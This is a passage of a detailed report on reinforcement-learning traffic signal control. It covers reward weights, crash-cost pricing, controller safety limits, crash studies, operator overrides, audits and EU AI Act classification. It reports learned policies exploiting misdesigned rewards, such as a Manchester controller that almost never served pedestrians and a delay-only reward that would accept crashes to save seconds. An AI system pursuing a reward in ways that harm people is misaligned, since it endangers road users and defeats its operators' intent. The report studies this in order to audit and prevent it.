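| Chicago, fixed-time | 93.7 | 92.0 | 295.0 |
| Chicago, bus weight 0.3 | 36.4 | 57.4 | 165.0 |
| Chicago, bus weight 0.5 | 30.7 | 58.3 | 173.7 |
| Chicago, bus weight 0.7 | 32.9 | 65.3 | 198.0 |

In New York, the weight worked as intended, saving buses five seconds and delaying other vehicles by two. In Chicago, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 did not clearly help buses and made the worst-off drivers wait 24 seconds longer. Adam and Schmidtner therefore recommend moderate weights, with high weights only in exceptional cases and a return to a lower setting if delays to other traffic pass a threshold.

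At a second Chicago junction, every weight gave other vehicles longer average delays than the fixed-time plan did. The researchers had tuned their training settings at that junction, so settings tuned for a different junction can't explain the longer delays. The controller also had no data on passengers, so an empty bus got as much priority as a full one.

### Putting a price on crash risk

Delay and danger are measured in different units, so combining them in one reward requires converting both to a common unit. Chan, Nassir and colleagues (2025) use Australian dollars in *Preemptive crash risk reduction through a real-time cost-based safety prediction model*.

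1. A simulation identifies near misses between vehicles and records how many seconds $t$ they were from colliding.
2. The researchers put the chance of a crash at $e^{-t/0.5}$, which is about 1.8% for a near miss at two seconds.
3. The angle of the conflict and the change in speed give the likely injury. Its price comes from the state agency Transport for New South Wales, which values preventing a fatal crash in an urban area at about $7.8 million and one with a serious injury at about $508,000.
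4. Each hour of delay to a vehicle costs $36.30.

At these prices, a fatal crash counts as much as about 215,000 vehicle-hours of delay. Because the full calculation is too slow for live control, a separate model learns to predict its result for each possible timing.

At a simulated junction in Melbourne, an RL controller trained on both safety and delay costs had 1.4% lower safety costs and 6.0% higher delay costs than one trained on delay alone. Its total cost was $2,380, compared with $2,342, even though it was trained to minimize that total. Training therefore failed to find the best policy, so the experiment can't show whether the prices put on safety and delay were reasonable.

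Some of the weighting is hidden in step 2. If the 0.5 were 1, the same two-second near miss would count more than seven times as much. In a variant that treated every near miss as a crash, safety costs far exceeded delay costs, and average travel time rose from 45 to 82 seconds. A council's approval of the official price of a fatal crash would not cover either of these assumptions.

A later controller from the same group, described in *Regulating jaywalking behaviour in adaptive traffic signal control* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), penalizes delay and the risk from people crossing on red, each scaled from 0 to 1 and weighted equally. In a simulated peak hour, 78 people crossed on red under this controller, compared with 194 under actuated control. Total pedestrian waiting fell by 36%, and vehicle delay rose by 9%. Under a version trained on delay alone, 85 people crossed on red, so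 most of the drop in crossings didn't depend on the risk term. The cost of near misses between vehicles, which the reward left out, tripled on average, but it varied so much between runs that the increase may be due to chance.

Studies of controllers trained mainly for safety report larger gains. US DOT's *Machine Learning Study on Two Signalized Intersections* (2023) describes an RL system that cut estimated collision risk by 43 to 45% in simulations of two junctions in British Columbia, with half the vehicles transmitting their own data.

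### Who sets the weights

In research, the person who writes the reward usually picks the weights. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), for example, lists the weight on waiting as 0.3 among its settings. Mirbakhsh and Azizi (2024), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal's Safety and Efficiency Improvement*, suggest that weights could come from experts, public sentiment or government policy, but these sources may disagree. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* explores taking preferences from an AI model to reduce tuning. However, this would leave part of a political choice to whoever selected and instructed the model.

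When a city installs such a system, the vendor, the city's engineers or the elected council could choose the weights. The vendor knows the software best but has a commercial reason to favor results that are easy to advertise, such as shorter car journeys. Engineers know the junction and can test what a weight does. But how much a pedestrian's minute is worth compared with a driver's is not a technical question, and residents who disagree with the engineers' choice can't vote them out.

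A council has that authority but can't debate a number for every junction. It could also easily misread a raw reward weight. In the Manchester simulations, raising the weight on pedestrians sometimes made them wait longer. It makes more sense for the council to set limits and priorities that residents can check, such as the longest acceptable wait at a crossing or the roads where buses come first. Engineers can then adjust the reward until the measured results match. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar target, an average pedestrian delay of 40 seconds, and a public agency in New South Wales publishes crash prices that others can use to weigh crashes against other outcomes.

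### Goals that resist measurement

Some goals for a street are hard to put into any formula. A detector can't measure whether parents feel able to let a child walk to school alone, or whether people enjoy standing and talking outside a shop. A list of weights that leaves out such goals may still look complete. Some people also object in principle to weighing deaths against delay.

The main reply is that signal timings imply a weight even if nobody states one. If a signal keeps the five pedestrians waiting for the sake of 60 cars, its timing implies that a pedestrian's time is worth less than three times a driver's. *Multi-Objective Multi-Step Adaptive Traffic Control (MOMSATC)* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of other multi-objective controllers, most of which leave the tradeoff between safety and delay implicit in a single reward. Its own system plans ahead without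 RL and makes the priorities explicit. Publishing a weight lets residents dispute it at a council meeting.

This reply is convincing for waiting time, since every signal already makes some people wait so that others can go. It is weaker for a child's walk to school, because a weight needs a measured quantity to multiply. A city can instead protect some of these goals with a plain rule, such as the compulsory pedestrian phase in the Traffic-R1 trial, which doesn't require anyone to put a number on the value of the crossing.

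## Safety limits and operator overrides

A compulsory pedestrian phase protects people only if the signal runs it regardless of what the software requests. Adaptive systems, learned or not, usually send requests to separate equipment that switches the lights. Some of that equipment's settings are limits that no policy can break. If those limits are too loose, a person has to intervene.

### From the policy to the lamps

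Suppose the north–south street has a green and a learned policy requests the east–west phase.

1. The request goes to the local controller, a computer in a cabinet beside the junction. If the north–south green hasn't reached its minimum, or people may still be on a crossing, the controller makes the request wait.
2. The controller runs the full yellow and all-red, and then gives east–west traffic a green. The policy can't shorten either interval.
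3. Load switches carry out the controller's commands by turning the power to each lamp on or off.
4. A separate device, the conflict monitor, checks which lamps are lit. If two conflicting movements have a green, it puts the junction on flash.

The controller also ends a green that reaches its maximum while someone is waiting elsewhere, even if the policy keeps requesting it.

*Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023) lists the controller, monitor, load switches and flasher as separate parts of the signal equipment. The separation matters because the controller can also fail. The patent *Methods and apparatus for an improved signal monitor* lists a faulty controller, bad load switches, miswiring and wrong voltages as causes of improper signals. A learned policy is a less likely cause because its requests must first pass through the controller.

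Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires a conflict monitor, an independent flasher and a manual switch that starts the flash. The flashing must continue even if a technician removes both the controller and the monitor. Signals usually flash yellow on the main road and red on the side road, though some junctions flash red in every direction. In Texas, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* calls for red in every direction after a malfunction. Pedestrian signals stay dark until the junction returns to normal.

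Engineers should train a policy under the same limits it will face on the street. If the simulator omits crossing times, the policy learns that changing phase takes about five seconds, but the controller on the street may hold a request for another 20 seconds while someone crosses. This puts nobody in danger, but the policy's estimates of the queues that follow will be wrong.

### How long a crossing takes

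The current edition of the US national manual is FHWA's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways* (2026). Its chapter *Pedestrian Control Features* recommends a walk signal of at least 7 seconds, followed by enough time for someone who leaves the curb at the last moment to reach the far side at 3.5 feet per second. For a road 60 feet (18 meters) wide, this clearance time is

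$$\frac{60}{3.5} \approx 17.1 \text{ seconds}$$

The whole crossing therefore takes 24.1 seconds. A flashing hand appears during most of the clearance time, and a steady hand must appear for at least 2 seconds before conflicting traffic gets a green light.

The manual adds a second check, for someone who leaves the push button at the start of the walk signal and walks at 3 feet per second. If the button is 6 feet from the road, that person needs 66/3 = 22 seconds, so 24.1 seconds is enough. On roads wider than 105 feet, the second check requires more time than the first, and the engineer has to lengthen the walk signal.

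The 2-second steady hand is mandatory, but the walking speeds and the 7-second walk signal are recommendations. A city can use a walk signal as short as 4 seconds where few people cross. In California, Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026) advises engineers to consider a walking speed of 2.8 feet per second where older or disabled people routinely cross, which would raise the clearance time on the 60-foot road to 21.4 seconds.

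The controller enforces whatever number an engineer has entered, even if it is outdated. At two junctions on Rainier Avenue in Seattle, the signals still gave people walking at 3.5 feet per second too little time to cross.

A long minimum green can also lead a controller that counts only vehicles to delay the crossing. At the Pittsburgh junctions controlled by Surtrac, which uses planning rather than learning, pressing the button typically adds 20 seconds or more to the phase's minimum green. Xie and colleagues calculated that serving pedestrians at one junction took 39 seconds from the main road, 26 for walking and 13 for yellow and all-red. If two people press the button a few minutes apart, the main road loses 78 seconds when each gets a separate walk signal, but only 39 when the first has to wait until the second arrives.

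### Long waits and risky turns within the limits

Crossing times don't limit how long people wait for a walk signal, and neither do maximum green times if the policy can skip phases. With a 60-second maximum, a policy could alternate all day between the main road's through traffic and its left turns without ever serving the side street. To prevent this, engineers can use a setting called recall, which makes the controller run a phase in every cycle whether or not anyone has requested it.

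Surtrac at first ran its phases in a fixed order. Xie and colleagues later let one junction skip its minor phases, and outside peak hours it often did. They found that the queue for one minor turning movement failed to clear in only 0.11% of cycles, but those drivers could also turn through gaps in oncoming traffic during another phase. Where drivers can do this, Surtrac might not run the separate turn phase until two vehicles are waiting.

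A conflict monitor permits left turns through gaps in oncoming traffic because engineers have configured it to treat the two movements as compatible, but these turns can still be dangerous. The National Academies' *Crash Modification Factors for Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) reviews an evaluation of five sites where drivers could originally turn left only on a green arrow. After engineers also let them turn through gaps, crashes between left-turning and oncoming vehicles rose to 3.7 times the expected number. At 71 other sites, where drivers could already turn through gaps and engineers added an arrow, these crashes fell by 14%, though total crashes hardly changed. Five sites are too few for a precise estimate, but a controller that skips arrows to save time could plausibly cause more crashes of this kind.

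Pedestrians face a similar risk. The US manual requires a red light for vehicles that would drive straight across an active crossing, but drivers turning from the parallel street can have a green light at the same time. Cities can choose to give pedestrians a head start of 3 seconds or more.

Short greens may also encourage drivers to run red lights. At one junction in Indiana, engineers raised a side street's green time from 20% to 24% of the cycle, and the number of drivers running the red each day fell by about 34%, according to the National Academies. If the effect also works in reverse, a policy that cuts a side street's green time could make the junction more dangerous without breaking any hard limit.

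### Crashes before and after adaptive control

Researchers report the effect of a new signal system as a crash modification factor, the number of crashes that happened divided by the number expected without the change. A factor of 0.87 means 13% fewer crashes than expected.

The expected number is hard to estimate. Cities often improve a junction after a bad run of crashes, and the next few years tend to be better even if nothing changes. To correct for this, many studies use the empirical Bayes method, which combines the junction's own record with a prediction based on similar junctions:

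$$E = wP + (1-w)O$$

$O$ is the number of crashes before the change, $P$ is the predicted number for similar junctions, and $w$ is the weight on the prediction. Suppose a junction had 30 crashes in three years, the predicted number was 20, and $w$ is 0.2. The expected number is then 28. If 27 crashes happen in the next three years, the raw count has fallen by 10%, but it is less than 4% below the expected number. A further step adjusts for changes in traffic.

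*Safety Benefits of Adaptive Traffic Control Systems* (Fink, 2013) compared junctions running SCATS in Oakland County, Michigan, with similar junctions elsewhere in the state. Other researchers have compared junctions before and after the installation of adaptive control. *Estimating safety effects of adaptive signal control technology* (Khattak, Magalotti and Fontaine, 2018) studied Surtrac and the commercial adaptive system InSync in Pennsylvania. *Crash modification factors for adaptive traffic signal control* (2020) covered many more junctions across that state.

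*Estimation of the Safety Effects of an Adaptive Traffic Signal Control System* (Ma, Fontaine and colleagues, 2015) uses data from Virginia. *Investigating the impacts of crash prediction models on quantifying safety effectiveness* (Jin, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2020) uses data from South Carolina. FHWA's *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* covers three states.

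| Source | Junctions | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink | 498, Michigan | Between junctions | Angle crashes up to 19% lower with SCATS |
| Ma and colleagues | 47, Virginia | Before and after | All crashes down 17%, no significant change in injury crashes |
| Khattak and colleagues | 41, Pennsylvania | Before and after | All crashes down 13%, fatal and injury crashes down 36% |
| *Crash modification factors for adaptive traffic signal control* | 342, Pennsylvania | Before and after | No significant change overall |
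| Jin and colleagues | 65, South Carolina | Before and after | Fewer crashes at most junctions |
| FHWA | 45, Florida | Before and after, with 42 comparison junctions | No significant change in all crashes |
| FHWA | 25, Texas | Before and after | No change in all crashes, rear-end crashes down 44% |
| FHWA | 68, Virginia | Before and after | All crashes down 13%, fatal and injury crashes down 36% |

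Fink's comparison can't show whether the Oakland County junctions were already safer before they got SCATS. Jin and colleagues, who reviewed the published version, add that it found no significant reduction in deaths or incapacitating injuries.

The Florida and Virginia junctions in FHWA's study all used InSync, so the brand can't explain why only Virginia improved. FHWA had no comparison junctions for Virginia. It allowed for a general trend, but anything else that made those roads safer around the time of installation could look like an effect of the signals. The Florida design was better, but it covered at most about two years after installation, so it could have missed a modest change in either direction. The two Virginia studies also have different results for injury crashes, even though both used crashes from 2006 to 2013.

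Khattak and colleagues found an improvement at 41 junctions in Pennsylvania, but the much larger study there did not. According to the National Academies, every statistically significant crash modification factor in that study showed an increase in crashes. Gayah and Donnell later put the factor for all crashes at 1.036, a rise of 3.6%, in *Updated CMFs for Adaptive Traffic Signals in Pennsylvania* (2022).

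*2022 Pennsylvania Highway Safety Improvement Program* (2022) explains why the state's transportation department, PennDOT, stopped paying for adaptive signals out of its federal safety funds that year. Rear-end crashes had fallen, but angle crashes, in which one vehicle hits the side of another, had risen. Crashes fell at three-way junctions and rose at four-way ones. PennDOT concludes that crashes typically increased at the four-way junctions, which made up 75% of the junctions, but an average rise across that group doesn't show that crashes rose at most of them.

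On this evidence, adaptive control doesn't reliably make junctions safer, and any average effect is probably small. A city might still adopt it to cut journey times. FHWA estimated that the benefits would be about 25 times the costs even with no safety improvement.

None of these studies describes its system as using RL, so they can't show whether learned controllers are safe. A small pilot can't show this either, because a 10% fall in crashes is distinguishable from chance only with about 730 crashes in the period before the change and a similar period afterward. If junctions average ten crashes a year, recording 730 crashes would take about three years at 24 junctions. The one-junction trial in Moreton Bay is too small to detect a 10% fall.

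### How operators step in

Operators can leave the policy running with tighter limits or take it out of control altogether.

| Intervention | Typical reason | What sets the timing afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Change a phase's minimum or maximum | Long side-street waits | The policy, within the new limits |
| Load a special plan | A sports event or closed road | A plan written in advance |
| Take manual control | A crash or an official visit | An operator or police officer |
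| Revert to stored timings | Failed detectors or communications | A fixed-time or actuated program |
| Put the junction on flash | Faulty equipment or repairs | Drivers, following the flashing lights |

Changing a limit is often the simplest remedy. At a junction with only two phases, cutting the main road's maximum green from 90 seconds to 60 shortens the longest wait on the side street by 30 seconds, without changing the policy. But tighter limits leave the policy less room to respond to traffic. If a phase has to last between 28 and 30 seconds, even an excellent policy can do little better than a fixed plan.

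Reverting to stored timings can prevent a much larger failure. In Al Rafi and colleagues' simulation, a learned controller with short-range detectors did far worse than a fixed-time plan. The software can switch automatically when a camera stops sending data, because that fault is easy to detect. A camera that misses one car in five may appear to work, so the software needs a separate check, such as comparing how many cars enter a road with how many leave it.

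Losing contact with other junctions is less serious for Surtrac, which calculates each junction's schedule locally. Xie and colleagues say it can mostly ignore temporary communication failures. A system that calculates timings on a central computer needs a backup plan stored at the junction. If nobody has updated that plan for a decade, it may suit the traffic badly when it takes over.

### Retuning Surtrac in Pittsburgh

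Pittsburgh's transportation department requested the Surtrac upgrade meant to lengthen walk signals. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the upgrade also included updating detection zones where the city had redesigned lanes since the original installation, and improving coordination between junctions very close together. The project reinstalled the software at all 50 junctions.

The new version first took control of a group of junctions and ran in shadow mode at the rest, calculating timings without changing the lights. Staff from Rapid Flow, the company behind Surtrac, studied the logs and made adjustments before giving it control of more junctions. Shadow mode can reveal a plan that would keep pedestrians waiting too long, but not how traffic would respond to it, because the recorded queues form under whatever system is actually controlling the signals.

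The upgrade also gave city employees a web-based screen called Rapid View. They can use it to change minimum and maximum phase times, watch traffic at each junction, and view statistics such as delay and the length of each phase over recent cycles. The screen alerts them when a camera or another component stops working properly.

An engineer who sees long queues on a side street can use this screen to shorten the main road's maximum green time the same day. The functions the university lists don't include changing what Surtrac minimizes. The city got better coordination with walk signals by commissioning an upgrade rather than adjusting a setting.

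Some cities switch a system off altogether, as Transport for London did with green by default at Bishopsgate when more cyclists rode through red lights.

### Why an override may come too late

An override helps only after someone has noticed a problem, and few agencies have the staff to look for one. PennDOT reports a backlog of evaluations because it is short of staff. Some of Pennsylvania's adaptive junctions had been running for up to eight years when researchers carried out the large 2020 study. Georgia's transportation department told the National Academies that it was responsible for 6,500 signals, which would take one engineer more than three working years to check at an hour each.

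Automatic alerts reduce this work, but most are for broken equipment. If every camera works and no conflicting greens appear, a policy can leave someone at the curb for ten minutes without triggering an alert. In the National Academies' small survey, seven agencies said they used signal data for safety decisions, and only one of them used the report on pedestrian delay. London switched its system off at Bishopsgate because staff were measuring how many people ignored the signals.

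An alarm for long pedestrian waits wouldn't need new sensors. Surtrac already reads from the controller whether someone has pressed the button and not yet received a walk signal, so software could alert an operator after, say, 90 seconds. The alarm would miss people who hadn't pressed the button, and the city would have to decide how long a wait is too long.

Operators may also lose the skills they need to take over. In the Traffic-R1 trial, staff spent much less time on signal timing. This saves work but gives them less practice at writing plans, and the people who remember how the junctions behave eventually retire. No traffic study seems to have measured this loss of skill. A city could guard against it by having its own staff run the stored plans for a few days each year, which would also test whether those plans still work.

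The supplier may control the most important settings. Changing what a planning program minimizes requires editing its objective and testing the result. Changing an RL policy's reward normally requires retraining the policy, which a city can't do without the supplier's simulator and training code. Adam and Schmidtner's adjustable bus weight avoids retraining, but only for the one tradeoff they built into it. A city can keep control of the minimum and maximum green times, the crossing times and the stored plans, because they belong to the local controller and work with any supplier's software.

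## How cities audit signal control

The local controller can also log every change of the lights, whichever company's software requested it. A city can use that log to check a supplier's system without relying on the supplier's own figures.

An audit here means checking a signal system against goals that its reward leaves out, or that its objective leaves out if the system doesn't learn. Routine monitoring checks for broken equipment and unusual traffic, and a vendor's before-and-after study usually measures what the system optimizes, so both can miss long waits at a crossing.

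By this definition, the Pennsylvania crash studies were audits, because the adaptive systems there set their timings from traffic flow without accounting for crashes. London's count of cyclists riding through red at Bishopsgate was also an audit.

### What the event log records

The Federal Highway Administration's *A Methodology and Case Study* describes a signal controller's log as a digital record of events inside the controller, such as a light changing from green to yellow. Digital controllers have recorded these events since the 1970s, but according to the National Academies, analysis of them attracted little attention until the early 2000s. Engineers call the results of this analysis automated traffic signal performance measures.

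An invented extract shows how a few of them work. The vehicle detector is 100 meters before the stop line, and cars travel at 50 km/h.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:00:00 | Main road green begins |
| 8:00:14 | Someone presses the button to cross the main road |
| 8:00:20 | A car passes the detector |
| 8:00:52 | Main road yellow begins |
| 8:00:58 | Walk signal begins |
| 8:01:05 | A car passes the detector |

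- **Time from button to walk.** The wait is 44 seconds.
- **Arrivals on green.** A car takes about 7 seconds to get from the detector to the stop line. The first car arrives at 8:00:27, on green. The second arrives at 8:01:12, while people are crossing. Half the arrivals are therefore on green, and a well-timed green wave would have a much higher share.
- **Split failures.** These are phases that end with cars still queued. They require a second detector at the stop line. If cars cover it for more than 80% of the green and more than 80% of the first few seconds of red, the green was probably too short to clear the queue.

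Cities can also count how phases end. The Utah Department of Transportation's *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures Methods and Assumptions Manual* includes steps for calculating how often a phase gaps out, maxes out or gets skipped. These categories suit actuated signals, but a learned policy has no gap timer, and if it also has no cycle, "skipped" has no clear meaning. For such a controller, the time since someone first requested the phase is a better measure.

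A large agency can't read these figures junction by junction. In *Scaling Detailed High-Resolution Data Split Performance Measures to Statewide System Level Management*, Li, Day and colleagues adapt the split-failure measures for a whole state, so that operators can find the junctions that most need attention.

Two suppliers' figures for the same measure may not be comparable. Indiana researchers published a common set of event codes in 2012, with help from three suppliers. As other suppliers adopted the codes, differences appeared in how they calculated the measures, according to the Transportation Pooled Fund, a program through which US states share research costs. A city comparing suppliers should therefore get the raw logs and calculate the measures itself.

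The detectors can also be wrong. The National Academies' *Performance-Based Management of Traffic Signals* advises agencies to verify that a new system reports accurate data, and one method is to compare each detector's count with its historical average. Verification is especially important in an audit because the log and the controller often use the same detectors. If a camera misses a fifth of the cars on a side street, the controller doesn't account for them and the log undercounts the delay.

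Data sent by vehicles avoid this problem. Connected cars in the United States generate more than 500 billion position records a month, accurate to about 3 meters, and the Transportation Pooled Fund has supported work that uses these records to estimate split failures, arrivals on green and travel times. But the records leave out pedestrians and cars that don't transmit data.

### People and trips missing from the log

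The log measures how long the signal takes to respond to a button press, even if the person who pressed it has already crossed on red. In that case, a camera records only the person's shorter wait. The log is the better measure of the service the signal provides, but an audit also needs the camera, which better measures what people do.

Cameras can also count pedestrians whom button presses don't record, but trips that people stop making on foot are harder to detect. Suppose 200 people a day use a crossing and wait 30 seconds each, for a total of 6,000 seconds. New timings raise the wait to 38 seconds, and 50 of those people start driving or stay at home. Total pedestrian waiting falls to 5,700 seconds, so the crossing appears to have improved. The city could find the drop by counting pedestrians before and after the change, but it would have to ask people why they stopped using the crossing.

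### Designing a fair trial

If a city wants to know whether a learned controller serves everyone at least as well as its well-tuned actuated signals, a sound trial would go roughly as follows.

1. Before it starts, the city publishes the measures it will use and what would count as failure. At least one measure must be something the reward omits, such as the share of pedestrians who wait more than a minute.
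2. The city switches between the two systems by day or by week, in an order drawn at random. It makes each switch overnight, so that a queue left by one system doesn't count against the other.
3. The sensors, intergreens and crossing times stay the same under both systems.
4. Someone other than the supplier calculates the results from the raw data.
5. The city publishes every measure it chose, separately for each type of road user and each crossing.

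Choosing the measures beforehand prevents a supplier from searching for a good result afterward. If a new system has no effect and someone tests 20 independent measures at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one looks significant is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

The trial also has to be long enough. If a crossing's average wait varies from day to day with a standard deviation of $s$, and each system runs for $n$ days, the standard error of the difference between them is

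$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

if the days are independent. With $s$ at 8 seconds and five days per system, this is about 5 seconds, so even a 10-second increase would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 20 days each, the trial could detect an increase of roughly 5 seconds.

Separate results for each crossing matter because the average can improve while one crossing gets much worse. Suppose pedestrians wait 40 seconds at each of ten equally busy crossings. A new controller cuts the wait to 35 seconds at nine of them and raises it to 75 at the tenth. The average falls from 40 seconds to 39, which hides the longer wait at the tenth crossing. The city would probably want to know about that wait if the crossing is outside a school.

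The Traffic-R1 trial alternated between systems but measured only queues and staff time, so it doesn't count as an audit. Even a sound alternating trial is too short to measure changes in crashes or slow changes in behavior, such as extra driving. To measure those, a city needs years of data from the roads with the new system and from similar roads that kept their old signals.

### The public record of the Cambridge crossing trial

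The British government publishes standardized records of algorithmic tools that public bodies use. One record, Greater Cambridge Partnership's *Smart Pedestrian Crossing Trial* (April 2024), covers the crossing in Cambridge where Starling Technologies tested its camera detector. The detector, which doesn't use RL, recognizes road users with a model called YOLOv4. The record is more useful for some of an auditor's questions than for others.

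| Question | Answer in the record |
|---|---|
| What is the system's objective? | A person sets it beforehand, "e.g. reduce pedestrian delay time" |
| Who checks the system? | A person inspects it during setup, and an outside signals expert validates it |
| How accurate is it? | 43.5% average precision on a standard set of images |
| What alternatives did the city consider? | "N/A" |
| How can someone appeal? | "N/A" |
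| What are the risks? | A link to the data protection impact assessment |

The entry on oversight is the most reassuring because someone other than the supplier or the city validates the tool. Staff can also review its data while it runs, including data on pedestrian delay and near misses.

The entry on objectives is too vague to audit because it gives an example rather than the objective in use and doesn't identify who chose that objective. Elsewhere, the record lists shorter waits for pedestrians and less impact on traffic among the benefits, but it gives no figure for how much traffic delay the partnership would accept to save a pedestrian a minute.

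The detector's accuracy figure, 43.5%, is its average precision, a combined score for how well it finds, labels and locates objects across many everyday categories. So the figure doesn't mean that the detector misses more than half of pedestrians, and a resident can't use it to work out how often the detector misses someone at this crossing on a wet night.

For risks, the record relies on a data protection assessment, which deals with personal information. Privacy is a real concern with street cameras. The record's list of what the tool "was designed to do" includes identifying individuals and tracking them across sites, although according to the same entry the tool stores no personal information. Those items may have come from a list of things the tool does *not* do. The record's own text doesn't cover the separate risk that a person in a wheelchair waits longer because the camera fails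 to recognize them.

Publishing the record was still worthwhile, because outsiders can see these gaps and ask about them. The record would be far more useful for an audit with a few more entries, such as the exact objective, the longest wait the city accepts and the measured results for each group of users.

### Which signal software the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. Whether a signal controller qualifies depends on what kind of software it is, what would happen if it failed and who operates it.

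Software that only carries out rules written by people isn't AI under the Act, so an ordinary actuated signal falls outside it. A policy trained by RL clearly counts as AI. Planning programs such as Surtrac are harder to classify.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A system has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only optimizes performance or makes a service more efficient has no such function. However, software is a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also includes the amended articles.

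A supplier of RL signals could argue that its policy only reduces delay and that separate equipment prevents conflicting greens even if the policy fails. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give this argument some support, because they recommend taking backup systems into account and exclude software that merely optimizes operations.

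The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, and also control systems that can prioritize some road users over others. The Commission writes that a malfunction in such a system could cause gridlock, block ambulances or make accidents at busy junctions more likely. A conflict monitor would not prevent gridlock or blocked ambulances.

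The guidelines are a May 2026 draft that predates the change in definition, so the final version may differ. For now, a European city that lets a learned policy change its lights should probably assume that the policy is a safety component.

The Commission doesn't classify traffic analytics as high-risk if they don't directly change the signals, which would seem to exempt advisory tools such as Google's Green Light. A system like Traffic-R1, which drafts complete timing plans for experts to approve, falls between advisory tools and direct signal control. The Commission warns that a supplier can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human to the process.

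Under the last condition, as the Commission interprets it, a system is high-risk only if its operator is a "critical entity", an organization that a member state has designated as essential under a separate law. The same controller could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another. Operators don't have to tell suppliers about this status, so residents may find it hard to learn which rules apply to their signals.

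### What the Act requires, and when

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data for training and testing, and keep technical documentation. The system must log its operation, allow human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity.

An auditor could use the documentation these duties require to find out what a policy optimizes. But for road traffic, the law mainly addresses physical harm. The draft guidelines exclude components designed only to prevent non-physical harm, such as a violation of someone's rights. The Act also requires public bodies to assess the effects of many kinds of high-risk AI on fundamental rights, but it exempts critical infrastructure from that assessment. A controller could therefore meet every requirement while making one neighborhood wait twice as long as another, provided nobody was in danger.

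The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

| Date | What applies to signal control |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments, including the new definition, are in force |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules begin to apply to road traffic systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they were in use before December 2027 |

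Older systems generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after December 2027. But public authorities run most traffic signals, so the 2030 deadline will apply to most of the rest. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from the European transport-technology partnership ERTICO, gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of what the December 2027 date covers.

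Suppliers still lack most of the technical standards that would help them prove compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration has promoted automated signal performance measures through Every Day Counts, a program that encourages state and local agencies to adopt proven technology. The measures work with any kind of signal control. An agency can use them to carry out an audit, but it must still decide which neglected goals to look for.

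### Eight checks for a reward

Trials and event logs reveal problems after a controller is on the street, but an auditor can find some of them earlier by examining the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. A reward that fails any of the first four is flawed, while failing any of the last four is a warning. The table applies the checks to a reward equal to minus total vehicle delay.

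| Check | Question | Result for the delay reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does it reward a method instead of a result? | Passes, unless someone adds a penalty for changing phase |
| 2. Preferences | Does it rank outcomes as people would? | Fails |
| 3. Risk | Does it accept only as much danger as people would? | Fails |
| 4. Loopholes | Does it encourage bad behavior seen in trained policies? | Fails if discounting is steep, because a lone car may never get a green |
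| 5. Missing goals | Does it leave out something people want? | Warning: pedestrians, crashes and emissions |
| 6. Double counting | Does it count one result twice? | Passes, unless it also includes queues or waiting time |
| 7. Trial and error | Did designers tune it until the policy looked good? | Unknown without asking them |
| 8. Full description | Are the formula, discount factor, time step and end of each run all public? | Depends on the supplier |

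The second check needs two outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way. Suppose 1,200 drivers lose a total of 20,000 seconds in an hour, and 30 people each wait ten minutes to cross. With different timings, the drivers lose 20,500 seconds and the 30 people each wait half a minute. Hardly anyone would make 30 people wait an extra nine and a half minutes to save each driver 0.4 seconds, but the delay reward is higher for the first outcome.

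The third check finds the risk at which the reward is indifferent between a safe option and a gamble. If $G$ is the total reward, $B$ is the safe option, $C$ is the gamble going well and $A$ is the gamble going badly, the probability $p$ of success satisfies

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

Suppose drivers lose a total of 20,000 seconds an hour when left-turning traffic has its own green arrow. Without the arrow, they lose 19,000 seconds in an hour with no crash and 120,000 in an hour with one, because the crash blocks lanes. The expected delay is the same with or without the arrow if the probability of an hour without a crash is about 0.99. A reward that measures only delay would therefore favor removing the arrow to save less than a second per driver, even if this caused a crash every 100 hours or so, because it counts only the delay from a crash.

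Rewards for self-driving cars did no better when Knox and colleagues applied the same checks to them. Seven of the nine rewards they could test gave a higher score to a drive that ended in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. None required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The published systems didn't necessarily drive that badly, because designers often adjust a reward until the behavior looks acceptable, as all eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had done. The seventh check is on the list because a reward tuned this way at one junction may work badly at another.

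*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people have to carry out these checks by hand, and that looking for every behavior a reward might encourage is impractical in something as complex as driving. A signal has fewer possible actions, so the search is easier, but still far from complete. The second check also works only where people agree, so it can rule out ten-minute waits at a crossing but can't settle how much a bus should count for.

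Auditors have to test the trained policy as well as the reward, because the policy can fail even when the reward passes an audit. The Manchester controller almost never let pedestrians cross, although its reward gave them the same weight as vehicles.

### Reward Reports

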